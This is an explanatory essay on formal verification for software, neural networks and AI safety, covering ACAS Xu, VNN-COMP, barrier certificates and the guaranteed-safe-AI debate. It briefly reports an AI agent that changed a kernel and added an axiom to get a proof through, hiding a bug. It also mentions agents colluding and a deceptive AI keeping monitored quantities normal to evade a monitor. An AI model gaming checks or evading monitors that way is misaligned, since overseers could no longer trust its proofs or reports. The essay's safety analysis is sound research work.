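Proofs that take little work to produce have encouraged people to verify software in bulk, which makes it more important to know what each proof assumes. OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, uses AI agents to prove that existing test programs for open-source libraries never crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. It has covered 239 test programs from 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

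*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a test program usually calls the library in one fixed order. In one example, the test opens a stream of data, reads from it once and closes it. That test can never crash, even though the library wrongly limits each read to the total length of the stream instead of what is left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a stream of 64, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end.

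The proof is correct, but it assumes a user who reads only once. Lim and colleagues want to replace these tests with programs that can make any sequence of calls the library allows. They have published such programs for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers, without finished proofs. Proving them is harder because the prover has to reason about arbitrarily long sequences of calls.

Another approach is to prove one theorem about the whole machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, along with several programs that run on it. Their main theorem is about console output. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem covers eight processor cores working at once, as well as power failures.

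This largely solves the problem of mismatched assumptions inside the software. AI agents wrote many specifications for individual functions, but people don't need to trust these, because they don't appear in the final theorem. If one function's guarantee doesn't match what another requires, Rocq rejects the main proof. The project took 102 days, produced 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, which wasn't designed for verification.

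People still had to design most of the abstractions and the rules for sharing data between cores. One agent, stuck on a proof, changed the kernel and added an axiom, which hid a bug it hadn't noticed. An automatic check now lists every axiom the main theorem depends on.

The theorem still assumes that the model of the computer is right. To test this, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, then proved that the model allowed the results they saw. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V model. The theorem also doesn't require the system to produce any output or to prevent one program from leaking data to another. If a user overwrites the command shell, the guarantee about the console no longer holds, although the kernel remains safe.

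Claims about AI agents that work together are harder to combine. Dantas and colleagues found no general method for verifying an arbitrary group of agents from claims about each one. Agents can collude, pass on authority they shouldn't, or spread one agent's mistake through the group. The protocol that carries the agents' messages is easier to verify. Engineers can prove, for example, that it never deadlocks, but such a proof doesn't show what the agents will use the messages to do.

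### What a system claim has to list

A claim about a whole system needs everything in the component claims, and also several things that no single component's proof has to mention. For the train, these include:

- **Every component, verified or not.** The list has to give exact versions and settings, and state what each unverified part could do at worst. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software written by AI agents, lists the source of random numbers, the network code, the compiler and the supply chain among the things its proofs have to trust.
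- **Every connection.** Someone has to prove that the sensor's guarantee implies the controller's assumption, including units, delays, and lost, repeated or reordered messages.
- **Everything the components share.** The door controller may need processor time at the same moment as the brakes.
- **What an outsider can observe or change.** This includes timing, radio signals and physical access to the train.
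- **The people involved.** A driver may be able to override the doors, and a mechanic may replace a sensor with one that uses different units.
- **The physical events that cause harm.** The controller's theorem is about commands to open the doors. Passengers also need the locks to hold when there is no such command.

Assumption E also has to be true of the physical train. The sensor measures speed by counting wheel turns. If the brakes lock the wheels on wet rails, the sensor reads zero while the train is still sliding, and a correct controller will allow the doors to open.

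## Proofs about neural networks and physical control

An engineer can read the rule that a train's door controller follows, but a neural network has only its trained weights, with no checks like *m* ≤ *a* for a proof to use. Once training ends, though, the weights stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function N that turns one list of numbers into another. Proofs about it usually have this form:

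> For every input *x* in region X, the output N(*x*) lies in region Y.

For an aircraft, X might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and Y every output that orders a turn.

### Bounding the output of a small network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their method on a network with one input *x* and two neurons. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which replaces a negative number with 0 and leaves any other number alone:

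> *h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
> *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)
> *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose the claim is that *y* is at most 1.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. This is true because *y* is the absolute value of *x*, which never exceeds 1 in that range.

The simplest way to prove such claims is with interval bounds, which track only the smallest and largest value each number can take. Since *x* is between −1 and 1, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because it treats the neurons as independent. For *y* to reach 2, *x* would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

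Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *h*₁ is 0, and if *x* is between 0 and 1, then *h*₂ is 0. In both cases, *y* is at most 1. But every neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could need 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. In practice, they often had to split only about 10% of the neurons before tighter bounds settled the rest.

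Straight lines give better bounds than intervals. Between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and leaves exactly 1, which proves the claim without any splitting. In a deeper network, each line leaves a small gap and the gaps build up from layer to layer, so the best programs combine lines with splitting. Even so, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, meaning that they should never approve a false claim but may fail to prove a true one.

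### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

Researchers compare these programs every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 programs. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a claim and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks varied enormously in size:

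| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Numbers that can vary | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A controlled machine stays in a safe region |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | A reworded sentence stays in the same class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | An aircraft gets suitable advice |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | An image keeps its label if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
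| VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | An image keeps its label when some or all pixels change |

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, supplied only 18 of the problems, so the winner's 94% is weak evidence of how well verification works on networks of that size. Language models are far larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16, and Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion. The ViT networks use the same transformer design as language models, but the team behind that benchmark used fewer layers and replaced one standard operation to make verification feasible.

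The claims also get weaker as the networks get bigger. For ACAS Xu, X can cover a wide range of positions and speeds, but for the image classifiers it usually covers only tiny changes to a single picture, so each new picture needs a new proof.

Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. The competition included a set of networks produced by state-of-the-art training of this kind. The standard-sized network trained to resist changes of 2/255 in each pixel value classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under any such change. For changes of 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35.5% would stay correct.

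The verifiers are part of the trusted base. The organisers hope eventually to require a verifier that reports that a claim holds to produce a proof that a small checker can examine. For now, they accept the verdict unless another program finds a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact real numbers, although networks run on rounded ones. The bank-transfer proof made a similar simplification when it assumed integers without an upper limit.

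AI has also made these tools easier to write. Vibecheck, which came second and solved 3,108 problems, was largely the work of Anthropic's Claude Code over two months. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but without proofs to check, this is only evidence from testing that the tool is reliable.

### ACAS Xu: checking the networks alone

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first computed a lookup table that gives the best advice for each situation, but the table took over 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small neural networks that together take less than 3 megabytes.

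Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for turning left or right, weakly or strongly, and for "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of its previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically (nine values).

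Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with their program, Reluplex, which searches for an input in X whose output falls outside Y. It starts with values that may violate some of the network's equations and fixes the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into cases only after repairing it five times. If the search rules out every such input, the property holds.

The results were mixed:

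- In two kinds of encounter with the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict". This held for all 42 networks tested, and took about 8 hours for one kind and 3.5 for the other.
- If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total, and ran out of time on the other four.
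- In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option. This was false for 35 of the 36 networks tested.

The 35 failures turned out to be a problem with the specification. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. On reflection, this behaviour was considered acceptable.

Katz and colleagues did not claim that Reluplex's answers were guaranteed, because it used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the errors small. Still, the earlier standard of evidence for the collision-avoidance system was 1.5 million simulated encounters, and no number of simulations can cover every value of five continuous inputs.

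### ACAS Xu: checking the aircraft too

None of those properties guarantees that the aircraft won't collide. A network can issue a turn advisory whenever the intruder is straight ahead, but still issue it too late or reverse it a few seconds later. A proof that rules out collisions has to cover the whole loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and the new course affects the next advisory.

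Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made the system's task as easy as they reasonably could by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every instruction exactly and immediately. An encounter counts as unsafe if the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

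They worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all the unsafe states into about 1.27 million groups, with positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks on the rounded states to check whether this produced the advice that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier state was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. If the aircraft were that far apart, they had found a route from a legitimate starting point to a collision.

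This usually took less than a minute. Rounding could have created false alarms, so Bak and Tran replayed the routes with the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came into range but couldn't get away in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. A third collision followed a sudden change from a weak left turn to a strong right one, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which is the same direction but a very different number as input to the network.

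Bak and Tran also proved a narrower system safe. Under the same assumptions, the aircraft never collides if it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the networks receive rounded inputs. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. It doesn't apply to the original networks, and it checks for collisions only once a second. The original networks did allow a collision at 964 feet per second, just outside the proved range.

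Random simulation would have found some of these failures. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 collisions on average, but when the vertical gap was closing, the average was 0.07, so most batches had no collisions.

These results show that the earlier proofs implied little about collisions, even assuming perfect sensors and an intruder aircraft that does nothing to make avoidance harder. The results concern the neural version of an early prototype, so the original lookup table and later versions of ACAS Xu may not have the same faults.

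### Barrier functions

Following every possible route is expensive. A barrier function avoids this by the same method as the invariant in the bank transfer. It assigns a number B(*x*) to each state *x* of a machine and its surroundings. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, set out several versions of the conditions. In a simplified form, with *f*(*x*, *u*) for the next state after a disturbance *u*, there must be a threshold δ such that:

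1. B(*x*) ≤ δ for every starting state *x*.
2. If B(*x*) ≤ δ, then B(*f*(*x*, *u*)) ≤ δ for every permitted disturbance *u*.
3. B(*x*) > δ for every unsafe state *x*.

The machine starts at or below the threshold, and no step can take it above, so by induction it always stays there. Every unsafe state is above the threshold, so the machine never reaches one.

Suppose a water tank overflows at 2.5 metres and starts with at most 1.5. Each minute a tenth of the water drains out and inflow adds *u* metres, where *u* is at most 0.2, so a level of *x* becomes 0.9*x* + *u*. B(*x*) can be the level itself, with δ = 2. Whenever the level is at most 2, the next level is at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2, so the tank never overflows. If the inflow could add 0.3 metres a minute, no barrier would exist, because a steady inflow of that size would push the level towards 3.

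In principle, every safe system has a barrier B, which could be 0 for each state the system can reach and 1 for all the others. But writing down that B requires already knowing which states the system can reach. In practice, finding a B simple enough to check is easy for a water tank and hard for a machine with many interacting parts.

### Training a network to supply the barrier

Engineers can train a neural network to serve as the barrier B. They sample many states and adjust the weights until the three conditions hold on the samples. A verifier then checks the conditions on every state in the region. If it finds a state that violates a condition, the engineers add that state to the training data and retrain the network. The barrier is a certificate, so they need to trust only the verifier and the model of the machine, not the training.

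This works for small systems. The 12 cersyve problems at VNN-COMP test whether such networks are valid barriers for standard control tasks with two to six state variables. Their combined time limit was about 20 minutes. Another benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a simplified quadcopter stable. The quadcopter has six state variables, and to make verification easier, the benchmark's designers replaced its equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. A proof therefore applies to that network rather than to the original equations.

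Repeating the cycle can take a long time. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that FOSSIL, an existing tool, often needs many rounds, each with up to 1,000 training passes. The paper's method trains on whole sets of states instead of single points, so the barrier is valid as soon as training succeeds. This removes the need for a separate check, but the proof then depends on the training code being correct.

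More state variables make the problem much harder. If a verifier divides each variable's range into just ten parts, six variables give a million cells and 20 give 10^20. Alavi and colleagues avoid this growth for monotone systems, in which a higher state or a larger disturbance never leads to a lower next state. For the water tank, which is monotone, an engineer needs to check only the highest permitted level with the largest inflow, because no other case leads to a higher level.

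Alavi and colleagues train barriers that are monotone by design and use a simulator to check them only at selected corners. Under some assumptions about how the states are divided, the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of variables. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659, where the methods they compared theirs with either failed to converge or ran out of memory.

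These impressive numbers depend heavily on the structure of the problem. The unsafe states also have to lie at the top of the range, so that anything higher than an unsafe state is unsafe too. This is true of overflowing tanks and traffic jams, but not of two aircraft, which are safe again once one flies far enough past the other. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system can include behaviour the original doesn't have, so a safe system may look unsafe after this conversion.

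### Cameras

All these proofs start from numbers such as speed, distance or water level. A self-driving car gets many of its numbers from a camera, and its engineers would like to prove something like "if there is a pedestrian in the image, the network detects them". But "there is a pedestrian" has no formal definition in terms of pixels. A pedestrian can be a child behind a parked car or someone in a costume. If anyone could write down exactly which images contain a pedestrian, they could use that definition as the detector and wouldn't need the network.

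Competition benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. They test whether the network still gives that label after small changes, so they don't cover pictures nobody has labelled. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by only 0.00025 degrees.

One way to cover more images is to train a second network to generate them. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for an aircraft moving along a taxiway. A generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings, and a controller steers from that image. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so a verifier can relate the steering directly to the aircraft's position. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can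 produce, which excludes puddles or fuel trucks if it never learned to generate them.

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and assume a limit on its error. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. If its camera never overestimates the distance to an obstacle by more than 2 metres, a controller that brakes as soon as the reading falls to 20.75 metres will stop in time, ignoring delays. The proof is easy and uses the assume-guarantee rule again. However, the car usually brakes earlier than it needs to, and nobody has proved the assumption about the camera. That assumption is also the one most likely to fail when it matters, because the camera can miss a pedestrian altogether, which breaks the 2-metre limit.

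### Statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the assumed limit with a measured one. Engineers collect, say, 999 images for which they know the true distance, and sort the network's errors from smallest to largest. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. In at least 990 of those places, it is no larger than the 990th of the original errors. So if that 990th error is 2 metres, the error on the new image will be at most 2 metres with a probability of at least 99%.

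This works for networks of any size, because it requires only running them. Two tools at VNN-COMP offer it for networks too large to verify exactly. But 99% is a weak guarantee for a car. At 30 images a second, an hour of driving produces 108,000 images, so the guarantee would allow over a thousand larger errors. To reduce the failure rate to one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 labelled images.

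The guarantee also requires the new images to resemble the old ones statistically. It can fail in the first snow of winter, in a city where nobody collected data, or when an attacker puts stickers on a road sign. Even on an ordinary day, errors come in runs, since a camera dazzled by the sun in one image will probably still be dazzled in the next. A proof that the car stops safely would need a limit on such runs, which the 99% figure doesn't provide. The alternative is to keep the camera out of the safety proof where possible, for example by using a runtime monitor and backup controller that rely on simpler sensors.

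### Language

Text has the same problem of definition as images, and it has no obvious measure of a small change. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if every word is different. In the safeNLP benchmark, programs generate rewordings of a sentence that should preserve its meaning. A language model turns each version into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer for every point in the smallest box containing all the versions. The benchmark has two such classifiers, one meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and the other for medical queries.

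The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers. The box may miss rewordings that nobody generated and may include sentences with a different meaning. The people who labelled the data decided which medical queries counted as risky.

The obvious claim to prove about a language model itself would cover every text up to some length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows why nobody can check such a claim by running the model on every input. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token texts. A verifier therefore has to use the model's structure or restrict the claim to a simply defined set of texts.

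*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries the first approach on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, to check whether its next token stays the same under small numerical changes to its input. The calculated bounds were sometimes wrong, so the method multiplies them by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it succeeded on 54% of the samples for one small size of input change. A factor of 2 removed all the wrong answers found in testing but lowered the success rate to 40%. Because that factor was chosen by testing on samples, the result is good evidence about GPT-2 but not a proof. It also covers only a single token, from a model thousands of times smaller than Kimi K2.

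## Whether the surroundings can be modelled well enough

A complete proof about a language model would cover only the text it produces. Whether that text harms anyone also depends on who reads it and what they do next, just as a collision depends on the other aircraft as well as on the advice from ACAS Xu. To prove anything about consequences, engineers need a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings.

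### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and Nora Ammann, proposed building AI systems around such models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their definition, a guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- A world model, which describes what each possible output of the AI would lead to.
- A safety specification, which describes which of those effects are acceptable.
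- A verifier, which produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

One of their examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison, and the verifier checks that the risk from a sequence stays below some limit. The guarantee can be a probability, and they would like society to decide through collective deliberation how much risk is acceptable.

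Formally, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Suppose engineers know that a valve sticks once in every 1,000 uses. The set then needs only one distribution. If they know only that it sticks somewhere between once in 100 uses and once in 10,000, the set contains a distribution for every rate in that range. The guarantee has to cover all of them:

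> For every possibility that the world model allows, the probability of an unacceptable effect is at most δ.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
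| 2 | Causal models generated by machine learning and tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks standing for some concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's outputs |
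| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Written by AI in parts that people audit | The same, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
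| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, or a full proof |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The numbers rank options only within a column. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Engineers can mix levels in one system, for example by modelling its sensors much more rigorously than the people around it. World-model level 5 suits properties such as memory safety, which a program can maintain whatever happens outside the computer.

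### The claim that provable safety is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything that follows from a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. They don't think tests can settle whether a system is safe, because an adversary can manipulate evidence but can't prove a false statement.

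They therefore want secure hardware to check a proof before it permits any dangerous action. To stop a terrorist group from releasing an engineered virus, computer chips would not run uncertified AI programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. They expect deployed AI systems to be mostly verified code instead of neural networks, with other AI systems extracting what the networks have learned.

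The logic is right for a computer that somebody has described completely, but it doesn't support the word "only". A proof may exist but be far too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that there is a hole. A hole may also be too hard to exploit. Cryptographers accept the risk that an attacker will log in to a computer by guessing its 256-bit key, because a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years on average to find it.

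Gödel's theorem also applies to the description of a machine, not to the machine itself. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this gap. They say any physical system can be approximated as a computation, but they list limiting the error in that approximation as an open problem.

### The argument in four premises

The case for guaranteed safe AI can be written as four premises:

1. **Modelling.** The world model covers every effect of the system that matters for safety.
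2. **Specification.** People can state formally which effects are acceptable.
3. **Proof.** The verifier can prove that, in the model, the probability of an unacceptable effect is at most δ.
4. **Confinement.** The system can take only the actions that the proof covers.

If all four premises are true, the real probability of an unacceptable effect is at most δ. AI has already made proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a model with billions of weights is far beyond what verification tools can handle. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this problem by checking what the AI proposes to do, so nobody has to understand the weights. The specification premise is also difficult to meet, because harm is hard to define even with a perfect world model.

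Confining AI is difficult. Some people hope to avoid dangerous AI agents by using AI only to develop verified tools. Hatfield-Dodds replies that somebody will turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and sending the answer to a robot. He also expects machine learning to keep outperforming handwritten software at some tasks, which would give companies a reason to use the unverified version. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global standard that all powerful hardware enforces. Without one, a verified gate at one company wouldn't restrain a copy of the AI running elsewhere.

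But the critics' main target is the modelling premise.

### Objections to the modelling premise

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs work on symbols and rules, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or society. For example, a DNA sequence could encode a new virus, or someone could insert it into human cells. To predict precisely what a new virus would do, he says, researchers would have to simulate years of its activity in a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

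Even with perfect rules, a model would need starting conditions. Dickson points out that in 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 × 10^21 bytes, and the map would still describe only one person at one moment.

Dickson also argues that if it were practical to prove that a drone can't hurt anyone, such proofs should exist by now, because they would be worth a lot of money. He knows of none for any engineered system in the physical world. Engineers did use formal methods on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

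His last point is that even if a proof describes a machine such as a DNA synthesiser perfectly, the buyer can't easily tell whether the one on the bench has the same wiring, or whether someone has added a back door. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all.

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that proving an AI safe relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. He also stresses that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. For example, researchers recently discovered RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and they have little idea what it does. This kind of ignorance is worse for a proof than complexity, because faster computers don't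 reduce it.

### Replies from physics and engineering

Omohundro has replied to Dickson that physicists do have complete rules for everyday conditions. Their theories have held up at energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves less than 10. This is a good answer to an older worry of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Such a revision would probably concern black holes or the early universe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification could also forbid the system from creating conditions that physicists haven't tested.

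Known physics doesn't meet Dickson's objection about biology, because nobody can compute what those laws imply for a human body. Omohundro points out, however, that proofs don't always require a simulation. Take a 1 kg weight on a spring. If *x* is its distance from rest, *v* its speed and *k* the stiffness of the spring, its energy is

> E = ½*v*² + ½*kx*²

Without outside pushes, the energy never increases, so *x* cannot exceed √(2E/*k*). If *k* is 100 newtons per metre and the energy starts at no more than 2 joules, the weight always stays within 20 centimetres. Nobody has to know where the weight started or follow its motion, so the method also partly answers the objection about starting conditions. But it needs a quantity that stays within known limits, and nobody has found such a quantity that shows a new virus is harmless.

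Engineers have found good approximations for many other things. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Omohundro proposes writing engineering design rules in Lean, so that anyone could check whether a bridge designed by AI follows them.

Bridges are a fair counterexample to the suggestion that formal models of physical things are always rough and short-lived. However, the rules for bridges are written for designers who want the bridge to stand. An AI searching for designs that follow every rule but still collapse might well find some.

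### Designing the system so that less needs modelling

Omohundro's best reply is to change what has to be proved. Engineers can design a system so that its safety has a short proof, rather than try to verify whatever already exists. Similarly, they can write a program so that it can be verified, despite Rice's theorem. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a regulator. The theorem would then be about signatures and the machine's controls, and wouldn't have to model the human body.

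This answers Dickson's objection about simulating bodies, at least for the synthesiser. He and Hatfield-Dodds were still right about the original proposal, because Tegmark and Omohundro had written that AI would make only designs that were "provably safe for humans". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes the narrower aim of building machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and Dickson's criticism largely doesn't apply to that aim.

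The narrower proof moves the biological question to the regulator, which fits Hatfield-Dodds's objection. Someone there has to decide which sequences to sign, and may misjudge a new one. A blacklist of known pathogens has the opposite weakness, since it lets through any dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. Still, biosafety committees already make such decisions in some laboratories, and a machine that can't bypass the committee is safer than one that makes any sequence a customer enters.

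The proof also has to remain true of the machine after someone could have tampered with it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, without which it can't work. They would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but that requires modelling the machine's surroundings again, on a smaller scale. Temperature, radiation and movement sensors cover the attacks that somebody thought of, which may not be all of them. An attacker could also trigger the sensors on purpose to disable the machine.

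### Conservative models

When engineers must model something they don't understand, they can use a conservative model, which allows for more possibilities than will actually occur. Dalrymple, Ammann and colleagues propose this for human behaviour, which nobody can model both accurately and readably. The world model would contain a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for each of them. For a warehouse robot, the model could allow a worker to walk in any direction at any moment, up to some maximum speed.

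This is a strong reply to the objections about incomplete rules and missing measurements. The engineers don't need to know what the worker will do or exactly where she is standing, as long as the set includes the truth. But they still have to choose what can vary. The robot's model may include every path the worker could take but omit the possibility that she throws something. The proofs that Spectre bypassed had the same weakness, since they allowed for any input but left out the cache.

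### Monitoring for departures from the model

Dalrymple and colleagues also want the system to check its world model while it runs. If the sensors detect something that the model ruled out, a simpler backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Engineers can also limit how long the AI may run before it needs a new proof. These measures are the best reply to the objection that the world keeps changing. For example, people may start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and a monitor could detect the change even if nobody predicted it.

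Monitoring works only if three times fit together:

> time to notice + time to reach a safe state < time until harm

A monitor can often detect a problem while a car still has time to brake. But a laboratory that mails a vial of a dangerous virus may notice nothing until people fall ill, and by then there is no safe state to return to. A monitor can also miss a pathway that none of its sensors measures, and a deceptive AI could keep every measured quantity normal.

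### Whether the objection applies to everything

Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies. One is that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This partly answers Hatfield-Dodds, since outsiders can examine an explicit assumption more easily than one implicit in training data. It also shows that proof and threat modelling are compatible, because a good world model has to start from a list of threats. But the reply supports only the claim that guaranteed safe AI is better than the alternatives. If every approach relies on beliefs that could be wrong, none of them provides a guarantee.

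Their other reply is that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate enough models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take. The AI's own model may also consist of weights that no person or verifier can use.

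Dickson doubts that AI will help with modelling in time. He expects it to be good at proving theorems, but sees little evidence that it can supply the missing biological knowledge or the measurements. The Signal project, where specifications took most of the human effort, fits his view so far. Omohundro answers that his proposals need no new science, only better tools for proving and formalising what engineers already know. That is plausible for locks, chips and signatures, but not for a proof about what a new drug or virus does.

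### What a 1% chance of a missing pathway does to a proof

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits a way in which the system can cause harm. Let *p* be the chance of such an omission, *q* the chance of harm if there is one, and δ the proved bound. Then:

> P(harm) ≤ (1 − *p*) × δ + *p* × *q*

If nobody knows anything about *q*, it could be as high as 1. The overall bound is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%, which is ten thousand times the proved figure.

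| Proved bound | Chance of an omission | Chance of harm if there is one | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | Unknown | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | Unknown | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | Unknown | 0.1001% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | At most 1 in 1,000 | 0.0011% |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger would leave the overall bound almost unchanged, but halving the chance of an omission would halve it. Beyond a certain point, then, the engineers should stop improving the proof and look for missing pathways, as Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

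The last row shows how much a good backup helps, such as a mechanical brake or a rule that the laboratory never holds enough of a substance to hurt many people. But the engineers need a reason to trust the figure of 1 in 1,000 when the world model is wrong, and a simulation based on the same world model can't provide one.

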